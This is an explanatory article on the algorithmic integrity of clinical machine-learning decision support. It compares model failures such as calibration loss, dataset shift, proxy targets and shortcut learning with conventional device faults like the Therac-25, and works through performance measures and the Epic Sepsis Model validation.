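# Algorithmic integrity failures in clinical machine-learning decision support, compared with conventional device failure

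## What is algorithmic integrity in clinical decision support?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, scores, readings or recommendations about a patient. In the older kind, people write the rules. *Current State and Near-Term Priorities for AI-Enabled Diagnostic Support Software*, a 2019 Duke University white paper by Daniel, Silcox and colleagues, gives the example of a medication alert that compares a patient's drug list with the interactions on the drugs' labels. In the newer kind, which uses machine learning, developers run a training program over the records of many past patients. The program fits a formula, called a model, that links what clinicians knew about those patients to what happened to them. Often nobody can make much sense of the formula by reading it.

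A model has algorithmic integrity when its output means the same thing for its current patients and data as it did when its developers validated it by testing it against known outcomes. Suppose a score of 20% once meant that about one patient in five would fall ill, but now means that one in ten will. The model has lost its integrity, even though the screen looks the same and the software reports no error.

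### Three kinds of tool

Some tools compute a risk score from the electronic health record. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* describes one at Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's hospital system, that estimates which cancer patients are likely to die soon and prompts their doctors to talk with them about treatment and end-of-life wishes. The score affects patients only through whether their doctors have these conversations.

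Other tools analyze images, such as IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Daniel and colleagues list three possible outputs, which are a referral to a specialist, a recommendation to screen again in 12 months, or no result because the photograph is too poor. The manufacturer gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, data from 900 patients with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and 90% of those without it.

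The newest tools use language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. One of them, Prof Valmed, uses ChatGPT 4.0 to search for answers in a curated database of guidelines and medical literature. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on how people talk about AI, a European approval in 2025 made it the first language model formally approved as a medical device. The FDA had authorised none for decision support by September 2024, when Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested two popular general-purpose models in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*. The models readily gave device-like advice even when told to stay within the FDA's guidance. Free text is hard to constrain and hard to score. A paragraph of advice has no threshold and no obvious rate of false alarms, so most of the measures below fit risk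 scores and image readers much better than language models.

### The path of one prediction

One example of clinical decision support is a score that warns of sepsis, the body's runaway and often fatal reaction to infection. A nurse records a temperature of 38.6°C and a heart rate of 118, and the laboratory sends a white-cell count. Software gathers these entries from the record, converts them to the units and scale that the model requires, and fills in missing values. This step, called input processing, produces a row of numbers. The model turns the row into a single score, say 0.31, and the program compares it with a threshold, say 0.25. Because 0.31 is higher, the program sends an alert to a doctor's pager. The doctor goes to the bedside and starts treatment, orders another test, or decides that the alert is wrong and does nothing.

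Someone has to choose the threshold, because the data do not determine it. A lower threshold catches more patients with disease but also flags more healthy people. *Development and validation of AI-Enhanced auscultation for valvular heart disease screening* describes a model trained to detect heart-valve disease from stethoscope recordings. At a threshold of 0.675, it caught 72% of patients with significant disease and correctly cleared 82% of those without it. The researchers chose that threshold retrospectively, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is, and a clinic more concerned about missed cases could reasonably have set it lower.

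The clinician's role also varies. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, point out that image-reading software may sort cases before a clinician looks at them, or may interpret them without a clinician's review. The same wrong score does different damage in each case. In a sorting tool, it delays a scan that a radiologist will still read, whereas in a tool that interprets scans alone, no clinician reviews the result.

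The model is one of several components that determine a decision support tool's output. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), therefore distinguishes "model" from "AI-enabled medical device". A small study, *Noninvasive prescreening of pediatric adenoid hypertrophy using quantified MFCC statistics*, shows why the distinction matters in practice. It evaluated a screening test for enlarged adenoids in children on 41 patients at a second hospital. To keep the test the same, the researchers had to carry over the list of inputs, the coefficients, the scaling and the cutoff unchanged. Only the coefficients are the model in the narrow sense, but changing the scaling can also change a child's result.

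### A working definition

"Algorithmic integrity" has no standard definition, and writers often use it and similar phrases to mean different things. In *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021), "algorithm integrity" covers reliability, legality, fairness and regulatory compliance. *A Multi-Dimensional Framework for Data Quality Assurance in Cancer Imaging Repositories* uses "integrity" much more narrowly, to mean that the references and links within a dataset are correct. For example, a hospital scores lower if it declares four images but sends only three.

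In computer security, data integrity means that nobody has altered the data without authorisation. Algorithmic integrity can fail even when data integrity holds. If a laboratory starts reporting a blood test in new units, for example, the results may arrive exactly as the laboratory sent them and pass a security check. But if the model still treats the numbers as if they were in the old units, its scores will be wrong.

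The definition at the head of this section breaks down into three conditions:

1. The inputs mean what the model assumes they mean. A field that held a laboratory value in certain units, from a certain kind of test, still holds that.
2. The software in use is the version that its developers validated, including the input processing and the threshold.
3. The outputs remain accurate and calibrated for the patients the hospital treats now.

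Patients need accurate and calibrated outputs, but the inputs and the version have conditions of their own, mostly because a hospital can check them sooner. It can check a data field or a version number immediately, but it can check accuracy only once it knows what happened to the patients. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 guide to using AI on tissue slides, advises laboratories to assess the impact of any change in scanner, staining, workflow, software or model, and where warranted to validate the tool again before switching it back on. A change may be harmless, and a new version may even be better than the old one, but the old test results describe the old version. Until somebody tests the new version, its scores have no established meaning.

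Meeting the input and version conditions does not guarantee good outputs, either. A hospital can run exactly the right software on perfectly clean data and still get bad predictions, because its patients or its treatments have changed. (The technical name for any such difference between the data behind a model and the data it meets in use is dataset shift.)

Integrity is also different from being correct. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) defines an algorithmic error as any inaccurate output and reserves the term "failure mode" for errors that recur under certain conditions. A model that missed 20 of every 100 sick patients at validation, and still misses 20 of every 100 today, makes errors every week but keeps its integrity, and clinicians know how far to rely on the absence of an alert. If it starts to miss 40 of every 100, it has lost integrity, even though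 most of its outputs are still correct.

Algorithmic integrity means that a model's accuracy, measured at a particular time and place, still holds where and when the model is used, so someone has to keep checking it. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) warns that a model validated on last year's data may no longer reflect this year's patients, even when its statistics look stable.

### Measuring performance: 1,000 patients

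One example illustrates most of the performance measures that recur in this subject. A hospital runs a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients for whom the model raises an alarm, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the illness for whom it raises no alarm, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The model gives more false alarms than true ones, even though it is right about 90% of patients without the illness, because they outnumber ill patients nine to one. Positive predictive value reflects what a nurse experiences, since she sees the 170 alarms but not the 810 cases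 in which the model correctly raised none. It also depends on how common the illness is. If the illness is rarer, positive predictive value falls while sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, is a poor measure of performance. The model is right for 890 of the 1,000 patients, or 89%, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right for 90%.

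Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value each describe a model's performance at a single threshold. To judge a model across all thresholds, researchers plot its sensitivity against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags at each threshold, and they measure the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Statisticians use the term "discrimination" for this ability to tell ill patients from healthy ones.

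Papers most often lead with AUC, which depends only on the order of a model's scores and doesn't measure whether they match patients' actual risk. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged, but a patient whose risk is 40% would then score 20%, and an alarm with a 30% threshold would fail to sound.

### Calibration

The halved scores have lost calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should turn out to have the event. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, say that researchers assess it far less often than discrimination. To show why this matters, they cite QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, two formulas that estimate a person's 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease. A study of 2 million patients in the United Kingdom found AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham,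 so Framingham discriminated slightly better. But Framingham overestimated risk, an error the AUC does not measure, and QRISK2 did not. At the usual cutoff of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while Framingham would select 206 because of its overestimates.

The least strict check of calibration compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. If the average prediction for the 1,000 patients above were 20%, the model would predict 200 cases when there are 100. A stricter check uses two numbers, the calibration intercept and the calibration slope. The intercept should be 0, and a negative value points to overestimation. The slope should be 1, and a lower value means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. A still stricter check plots observed against predicted risk over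 the whole range. Van Calster and colleagues regard perfect calibration, for every combination of patient characteristics, as utopian and advise against aiming for it.

Even the curve requires a lot of data, with a suggested minimum of 200 patients who have the event and 200 who don't. If one patient in ten falls ill, as in the table, reaching that minimum takes 2,000 patients, which may take a small hospital a long time.

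### Ground truth, locked models and external validation

All of these measures compare the model's output with ground truth, the diagnosis or outcome taken as confirmed, which can be wrong. For the stethoscope model, ground truth was an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, which is about as reliable a reference as is available. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, it was a set of annotated images. Annotations can be wrong, and if a model reproduced the annotators' mistakes, those mistakes would be counted as correct.

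Developers also have to decide whether the model may keep learning from new patients once it is in use or should be locked. A locked model's parameters, the numbers inside the formula, do not change unless someone installs a new version. *Legal and ethical principles governing the use of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that the FDA defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same output each time for the same input. Locking helps a great deal with the version condition, because the hospital gets the same model the developers tested. It does not help when inputs change their meaning or patients no longer resemble the old ones, and a locked model can go out of date because it does not adapt to these changes.

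A good score on the developers' own data is weak evidence of how well a model will perform elsewhere. Models often overfit, which means they capture chance quirks of the training data along with the real pattern. Internal validation, which tests the model on held-back patients from the same source, catches some of this. External validation is a harder test because it uses patients from a place or period that was not used to build the model. It can also show that predictions are generally too high or too low. Internal validation rarely shows this, because the average prediction on the developers' own data matches the event rate more or less automatically.

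Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts obstructed coronary arteries in people with chest pain. Researchers developed it using data from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. Other researchers then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, 44% of whom had the disease. The model overestimated their risks (calibration intercept −1.04) and made predictions that were too extreme (calibration slope 0.63). Its discrimination was moderate, with an AUC of 0.69. Only the test on local patients revealed the overestimation, because the difference in prevalence, which anyone could have looked up beforehand, suggested that the model would underestimate risk.

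Re-estimating the coefficients on the Innsbruck patients improved the model's calibration for that hospital. This does not establish whether the updated model would suit a hospital in another city, or the same hospital five years later. *All models are local* (2023) therefore calls for replacing external validation with local validation that hospitals repeat for as long as they use the model.

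## How do conventional medical devices fail, and what is different about a learned model?

Hospitals recheck much of their equipment for as long as they use it. A technician regularly tests an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, because its motor, battery and seals wear out. A learned model has no parts that wear out, so a hospital has to recheck it for other reasons, and the methods that work for pumps only partly apply.

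Engineers divide device failures into two kinds. Bell, who once chaired an international working group on functional safety, separates physical faults, such as wear and tear that occurs at random times, from systematic faults, such as errors in a system's specification or design.

### Random hardware faults

A random hardware fault is a physical failure of one unit at an unpredictable time. A maintenance department with records on thousands of pumps can't tell which one will fail on a given day, but it can estimate quite well how many will fail in the next year. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronic systems, relies on this predictability. According to a note in the standard, reproduced in *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can predict failure rates from random hardware faults with reasonable accuracy, but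 not those from systematic faults.

The failure rate is the share of working units that fail in a given period, and it changes with age. It starts high because some units leave the factory with weak parts. It then falls to a low, flat level for years and rises again as parts wear out. Engineers call this pattern the bathtub curve. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, name its phases burn-in, useful life and wear-out, and describe the effect of ageing during useful life as negligible.

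During the flat stretch, a pump that has lasted six years is no more likely to fail in the next year than one that has lasted two, so replacing a sound part in mid-life does not make failure less likely. The risk still adds up over time. A pump with a 1% chance of failing in each year of its useful life has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of lasting ten such years. Scheduled replacement is useful just before wear-out, and manufacturers can catch many early failures by running new units for a while before shipping them.

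During a device's useful life, designers can at best detect failures and make them harmless. A pump tests itself when a nurse switches it on, and it sounds an alarm if the line is blocked or the battery is low. Designers also add redundancy, a second component that can do the job if the first fails. If two power supplies each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail that year is 1 in 10,000.

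The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A leak that soaks both power supplies is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components at once. In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand counts a layer of protection as independent only if its designers can show that no common cause could disable it along with another layer.

### Systematic faults and the Therac-25

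A systematic fault is a flaw in design, specification or code. Every copy has the flaw, and IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, which draws on an international reliability report, puts the probability of failure at 1 once the triggering conditions occur. A spare unit or new part of the same design offers no protection, because it has the same flaw. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, defines such a failure as one whose cause can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar.

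The best-known medical example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. The company installed eleven, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six people massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from FDA documents, lawsuits and letters.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times higher, because a metal filter absorbed most of the beam's energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable set for electrons, the full beam would reach the patient unfiltered. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection.

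In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing a man for his ninth treatment, an electron dose of 180 rads. She typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor back up and changed it to "e", then pressed the return key until the screen showed that the beam was ready. One part of the program had read the mode and set the beam strength before she corrected it, and did not read the mode again. Another part read the corrected mode and moved the turntable. Apparently no code compared the two settings. The machine fired, stopped, and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, along with a delivered dose of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

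Later simulations estimated the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient died five months after the overdose. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the error. The hospital's physicist found the calibration satisfactory and put the machine back into service. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. The physicist and the operator then worked out that the fault appeared only when someone edited the entry quickly. The physicist had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will.

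The Therac-20 contained the same bug. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on one of these machines tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began to use it, then stopped for months. The students were making unusual edits that set off the bug, and the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the problem looked like flaky hardware. Leveson and Turner call the bug "just a nuisance" on the Therac-20.

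Software does not wear out, because a program runs the same instructions every time. AECL's 1983 hazard analysis of the Therac-25 correctly assumed this. But as Leveson recounts in *Medical Devices*, the analysis also left out any remaining programming errors and attributed computer errors to faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion, without justification. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients in two years before the first serious accident there, which happened when an operator who had become faster with practice typed quickly enough to trigger a fault already in the code.

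AECL also treated a possible design fault as a random one. After an earlier overdose in Hamilton, Canada, it assumed that a small switch had briefly failed, though its engineers could not reproduce the failure or find anything wrong with the switch. It modified the machines and told customers that the hazard rate had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. Three months later, a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, overdosed a woman. The physicist there later wrote that, given such an improvement in safety, the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault.

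### What the safety standards assume

Manufacturers of medical software work mainly with two standards, ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62304 for developing and maintaining the software. Medical Device HQ's *Medical device software risk management and IEC 62304 terminology* explains that ISO 14971 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

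Software is hard to fit into a calculation based on probability. BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* says that software is not itself a hazard, but can contribute to a hazardous situation through a sequence of events. Analysts are supposed to identify each sequence and find a point where something can interrupt it. For the Therac-25, that point was easy to identify because a circuit could block the beam whenever the turntable was in the wrong place. For a sepsis score, the sequence might be that the hospital's patient population changes, scores come out too low, no alert sounds and treatment starts late. An analyst can describe that sequence in advance but can't add a circuit to interrupt it, so somebody has to notice that the scores are too low.

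The 2006 edition of IEC 62304 required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability of failure wherever software that did not follow its specification could cause a hazard. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, says the aim was to stop companies from arguing that a bug was unlikely, and that a 2015 amendment limited the assumption to assigning a safety class. The institute suggests that companies can assume at most a 1 in 100 chance of failure per use if they follow good practice and test nearly all of their code. It gives no data for this figure, which is best read as a rule of thumb.

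IEC 61508 handles the same difficulty by excluding systematic failures from its calculations. exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures* traces this to a decision by the standards committee, which reasoned that a systematic failure can be permanently fixed once found. That is reasonable for a coding error, but much less so for a model that no longer fits its patients, since the patients can change again.

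Specifications are a bigger problem than probabilities. IEC's *Medical device software* (2014), a companion report to IEC 62304, lists the stages of development: developers analyse the requirements, design the software, build and verify each unit, test the units together, test the whole system and release it. This process works well when people can write down what the software must do. For example, a tester can check in an afternoon whether software meets the requirement "Send an alert within one minute if the score exceeds 0.25".

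Nobody can write out the steps for "give a high score to patients who are developing sepsis", which is why developers train a model to do it. They can write down a target for a group, such as a sensitivity of at least 80% among adult inpatients, and test the model on a sample. Passing the test shows that the model met the target for patients like those in the sample. The 2015 amendment to IEC 62304, *Medical device software*, excludes validation and final release from the standard's scope, even for a device that consists entirely of software. A company can therefore comply fully with IEC 62304 without having shown that its model works on patients.

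### The legal meaning of malfunction

US rules on device reporting define a malfunction as the "failure of a device to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended". The specifications include all claims on the device's label. The rules on postmarket surveillance similarly define "device failure" to cover any deviation from a device's specifications or intended use, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. A manufacturer does not have to report every malfunction, but it must report one that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

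This wording is broad enough to cover a model that has lost its integrity. If a retinal image reader is labeled as having 87% sensitivity but now finds only 70% of diseased eyes, it no longer meets its specifications, even though nothing has broken and the code is unchanged.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. They argue that problems such as a change in the patient population do not fit the FDA's malfunction categories, and note that the reporting system grew out of one for hardware such as stents and hip implants. The definition of a malfunction seems less of an obstacle than the form of the reports, because each report describes one event, and one wrong prediction proves little about a model. Labels also matter. If a label gives a figure for sensitivity but none for calibration, the model can lose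 its calibration without contradicting any number the manufacturer has published, and a critic would have to argue that it no longer performs "as intended".

### Hardware, ordinary software and learned models compared

The table compares typical cases. The program around a model can also have ordinary bugs, so "learned-model failure" here means only a loss of accuracy or calibration.

| | Hardware fault | Ordinary software bug | Learned-model failure |
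|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Wear, damage or a defective part | An error in the code or its requirements | A mismatch between the fitted formula and the patients or data it now meets |
| Onset | Unpredictable for one unit, predictable on average for many | Present from release, appears when its conditions occur | Present at installation, or sudden or gradual later |
| Written specification to violate | Yes, for each unit | Usually, for each function | Only for groups of patients, if at all |
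| Visibility in one case | Often high: an alarm, a stoppage or a reading that a technician can check | Varies from a crash to a plausible wrong number | Usually low: a wrong score looks like a right one |
| Spread across sites | One unit, unless units share a cause | Every copy of that version | The same model everywhere, but its errors can differ by site |
| Reproducibility | Often possible on a test bench, though some faults are intermittent | Reliable once someone knows the conditions | A locked model repeats each output, but measuring the failure takes many patients |
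| Repair | Replace or adjust the part | Correct the code, test it and send it to all users | Correct the inputs, recalibrate or retrain, then validate again |

If a group of hospitals owns 200 pumps, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, about two will fail in an average year, each at one bedside. There is a 13% chance that none will fail and about a 5% chance that five or more will. The chance that all 200 will fail in the same year is too small to need planning for.

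Suppose 100 hospitals install the same model, which has a 1% chance of containing a serious defect. The expected number of hospitals with a defective model is one, the same as if each hospital had its own model with an independent 1% chance of a defect. But with separate models, usually zero, one or two hospitals would have a defective one, whereas with a shared model there is a 99% chance that no hospital has the defect and a 1% chance that all 100 do.

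A learned model's failure can have a large effect in total but a small one at any single hospital. For example, a model used at 100 hospitals might once have missed 20 of every 100 sick patients and now miss 40. If each hospital sees 100 such patients a year, the hospitals together miss 2,000 more patients a year than before, but each misses only 20 more, spread over twelve months and many doctors.

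The defect is present at all 100 hospitals, but it will not necessarily cause harm at each one. A model that reads scans from one brand of scanner badly will do so only at hospitals that use that brand. This makes a shared defect harder to recognise, because a hospital that asks its neighbours about the problem may hear that their copies work well.

### What hardware and ordinary software have in common with models

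Hardware can fail silently too. A blood-pressure sensor that drifts out of calibration may read ten points low for months without an alarm, and a doctor will see a believable number. In the Therac-25, the beam overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading during a massive overdose.

A technician can catch a drifting pressure sensor by applying a known pressure and comparing the reading, and that reference stays valid from year to year. A hospital could test a model in a similar way by running it every month on a few hundred old cases with known diagnoses. This test is worth running because it would reveal an altered version or a damaged installation. But a locked model would keep passing it even as the hospital's current patients became less like the stored cases. The hospital can detect that problem only by testing the model on recent patients with confirmed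 diagnoses.

The line between random and systematic faults is also less firm than the standards suggest. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, raises the argument that early chip failures are systematic because the factory should have found and removed the cause. The figure of two failures among 200 pumps depends on the pumps failing independently, but a bad batch of batteries can disable many of them in the same month.

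Ordinary software is fully subject to common-cause failure. A coding error in the Therac-25 was present in every machine that ran the same version. Ordinary software also depends on its surroundings, and hand-written alert rules in hospitals have stopped firing after a change elsewhere in the record system. Leveson and Turner regard the Therac-25 as unusual because coding errors were involved at all. They write that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, including environmental conditions that the designers omitted or mishandled. They conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, not the software alone.

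This evidence supports the claim in *Algorithms as medical devices* (Ordish, Murfet and Hall, 2019) that machine learning is "not necessarily qualitatively different" from hand-programmed software. A locked risk score with ten inputs, for example, is much like an ordinary calculator. The paper notes that some models are fairly transparent and that many never retrain after release, and it warns regulators against treating the whole field like its most exotic examples.

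### What remains distinctive

By contrast, Kim (2026) argues in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that the FDA made a category error when it classified such models as devices. His strongest point is that models and ordinary software get their behaviour in different ways. Programmers write each function of ordinary software for a known purpose, so a reviewer can read the code and check whether it turns the right inputs into the right outputs. A model's parameters are set by a training program, and nobody designed any of them to do a particular job. The model's general structure reveals little about what it does either, because researchers have used the same type of neural network to recognise speech, images and the traces of subatomic particles. Kim concludes that only testing on data can establish whether complex models work.

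Kim exempts simple linear models, which he considers at least as easy to inspect as code. The exemption makes sense if the concern is that nobody can understand the model, but it doesn't help much with integrity. A doctor can read every coefficient in a ten-input formula and still not know whether they fit the ward's current patients.

A learned model's correctness is also statistical, unlike a radiotherapy machine's. A dose of 16,500 rads instead of 180 is wrong regardless of how other patients were treated, but a predicted sepsis risk of 31% may be a good prediction even if the patient stays well. The Tyler physicist needed to reproduce the fault only once to prove that the Therac-25 was defective. A hospital that suspects that its sepsis score has become less accurate needs data from enough patients to distinguish a real decline from chance.

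Decision support tools also lack the usual protection from outside the software. A fuse could protect a patient from the Therac-20's software errors because the danger was physical, and a circuit could detect it without any information from the program. A decision support tool produces advice, which a circuit cannot check in this way. The Johner Institute recommends safeguards outside the software wherever possible, but concedes that they do not work for standalone software. A second model trained on the same records is a weak substitute because it will probably make many of the same mistakes. That often leaves the clinician as the only safeguard. Physical devices have been losing some of their outside protection too. In *The Therac-25*, a look back at the case after thirty years, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

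The maker of a model has little control over the conditions that determine whether the model works. A pump manufacturer can state which temperatures and fluids its pump tolerates, and a hospital can stay within those limits. A model's accuracy depends on which patients the hospital treats, how the laboratory measures their blood and how doctors treat them, and no manufacturer can list all of that in a manual. The Therac-25 also depended on something outside its maker's control, the operator's typing speed. But once AECL understood the problem, it could write code that worked at any typing speed, whereas nobody can fit a model that will be right for every future group of patients.

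## How can a model be wrong from the day it is installed?

A model can give misleading output on its first day in a hospital, even with clean inputs, the right software version and patients much like those its developers studied. The fault then lies in how the developers built or tested it. The usual tests can miss this fault because developers often test a model on data with the same flaw as its training data.

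### Predicting the wrong thing

Developers can train a model only on recorded outcomes. Often nobody recorded what clinicians want to know, so developers use a proxy, a recorded outcome that usually correlates with it.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such proxy in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. US hospitals used a commercial model to choose patients for a programme of extra help for people with complicated illnesses, such as more attention from nurses. The hospitals wanted the patients with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Sick people generally need more care, which raises their costs, but cost also depends on whether people can get to a doctor and how doctors treat them.

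The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. At the score that automatically flagged patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Care for Black patients had cost about $1,800 less a year than for equally sick white patients, so the model gave them lower scores. The researchers estimated that closing the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score would raise the Black share of flagged patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

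The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test against actual costs would have found little wrong with it. In a narrow sense it had integrity, but the hospital treated its cost forecast as a measure of need. When the researchers and the manufacturer retrained the model on a mix of health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%, which is good evidence that choosing cost as the target had caused most of the problem.

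### Shortcuts

A model can also make correct predictions from features that have nothing to do with disease. Training adjusts the formula to reduce errors on the training data, so the model can come to rely on any feature that reduces them. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed how a model can be wrong from the day it is installed in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on held-back images from both places and on images from Indiana University. Because about 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of the NIH images did, ranking those images by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.86.

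The networks could recognise which hospital an X-ray came from in more than 99.9% of cases, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image. The pneumonia model trained on both hospitals' images had an AUC of 0.93 on held-back images from those hospitals and 0.82 on images from Indiana. Pooling two hospitals with such different rates of pneumonia made the hospital an unusually useful shortcut for predicting the disease. Images from a single hospital can also contain a shortcut, for example if technicians use a portable machine for patients too ill to leave their beds.

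The performance of more recent imaging models still depends on the scanner. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. When researchers trained a model on images from one manufacturer's scanners or one imaging protocol and tested it on others, its AUC fell by an average of 0.05. This fall does not prove that the model had learned a shortcut, because scanners also differ in how they show the tumour itself, but either cause would make the model perform worse at a hospital whose scanners differ from those used in training.

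Language models can also rely on shortcuts. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 68 multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers". A model that worked out each answer from the case should have lost little accuracy. The six models they tested lost between 9 and 38 percentage points, which suggests that the models had partly been matching familiar answers to familiar questions. Accuracy fell least for DeepSeek-R1, which its developers had trained to work through problems step by step. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the result is better evidence about the weakness of exam scores than about the latest models.

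### Good averages that hide a failing group

Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a disease have an obvious form of it and 20 have a subtle form. A model that detects 95% of the obvious cases and half of the subtle ones has an overall sensitivity of 86%, which looks respectable but hides the poor detection of subtle cases. *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem hidden stratification.

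One example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by putting a tube called a chest drain through the chest wall to let the air out, and the drain is visible on an X-ray. In a widely used public collection of chest X-rays, about 80% of the test images with a pneumothorax also showed a drain. The labels didn't record drains, so a radiologist had to mark them. A model's AUC for detecting pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain, whose doctors had already diagnosed and treated them, and 0.77 for patients without one.

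The overall AUC could not have revealed this problem. Someone had to suspect that drains mattered and then label them, and there is no complete list of groups to check.

Larger training sets have not solved the problem. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models that learn from X-rays and their written reports. The models missed disease in marginalised groups more often than radiologists did, and the gap was even wider for some people in more than one of these groups, such as Black women.

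### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that many US hospitals use. Its first sepsis model was a fairly simple formula that added up weighted inputs from the record to give a score from 0 to 100. Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

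The study was retrospective and covered 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The software calculated a score every 15 minutes, and a score of 6 or more counted as an alert. The table gives the published counts, with the remaining cells filled in by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
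|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of those alerts were correct. An alert was most likely to help patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but the model flagged just 183 of them, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

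The AUC was 0.63, far below Epic's own figures. Those ran from 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the US institute that supported the research, gives the lower end as 0.77.

Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. It also said the threshold of 6 was relatively low, and better suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients than to ward doctors and nurses.

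The choice of threshold does not explain much. A different threshold would not have changed the AUC of 0.63, and a higher one would have missed more than 67% of cases. The threshold used, 6, was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. The argument about tuning is stronger, but if it is right, Epic's published accuracy was a poor guide to the model's performance as supplied.

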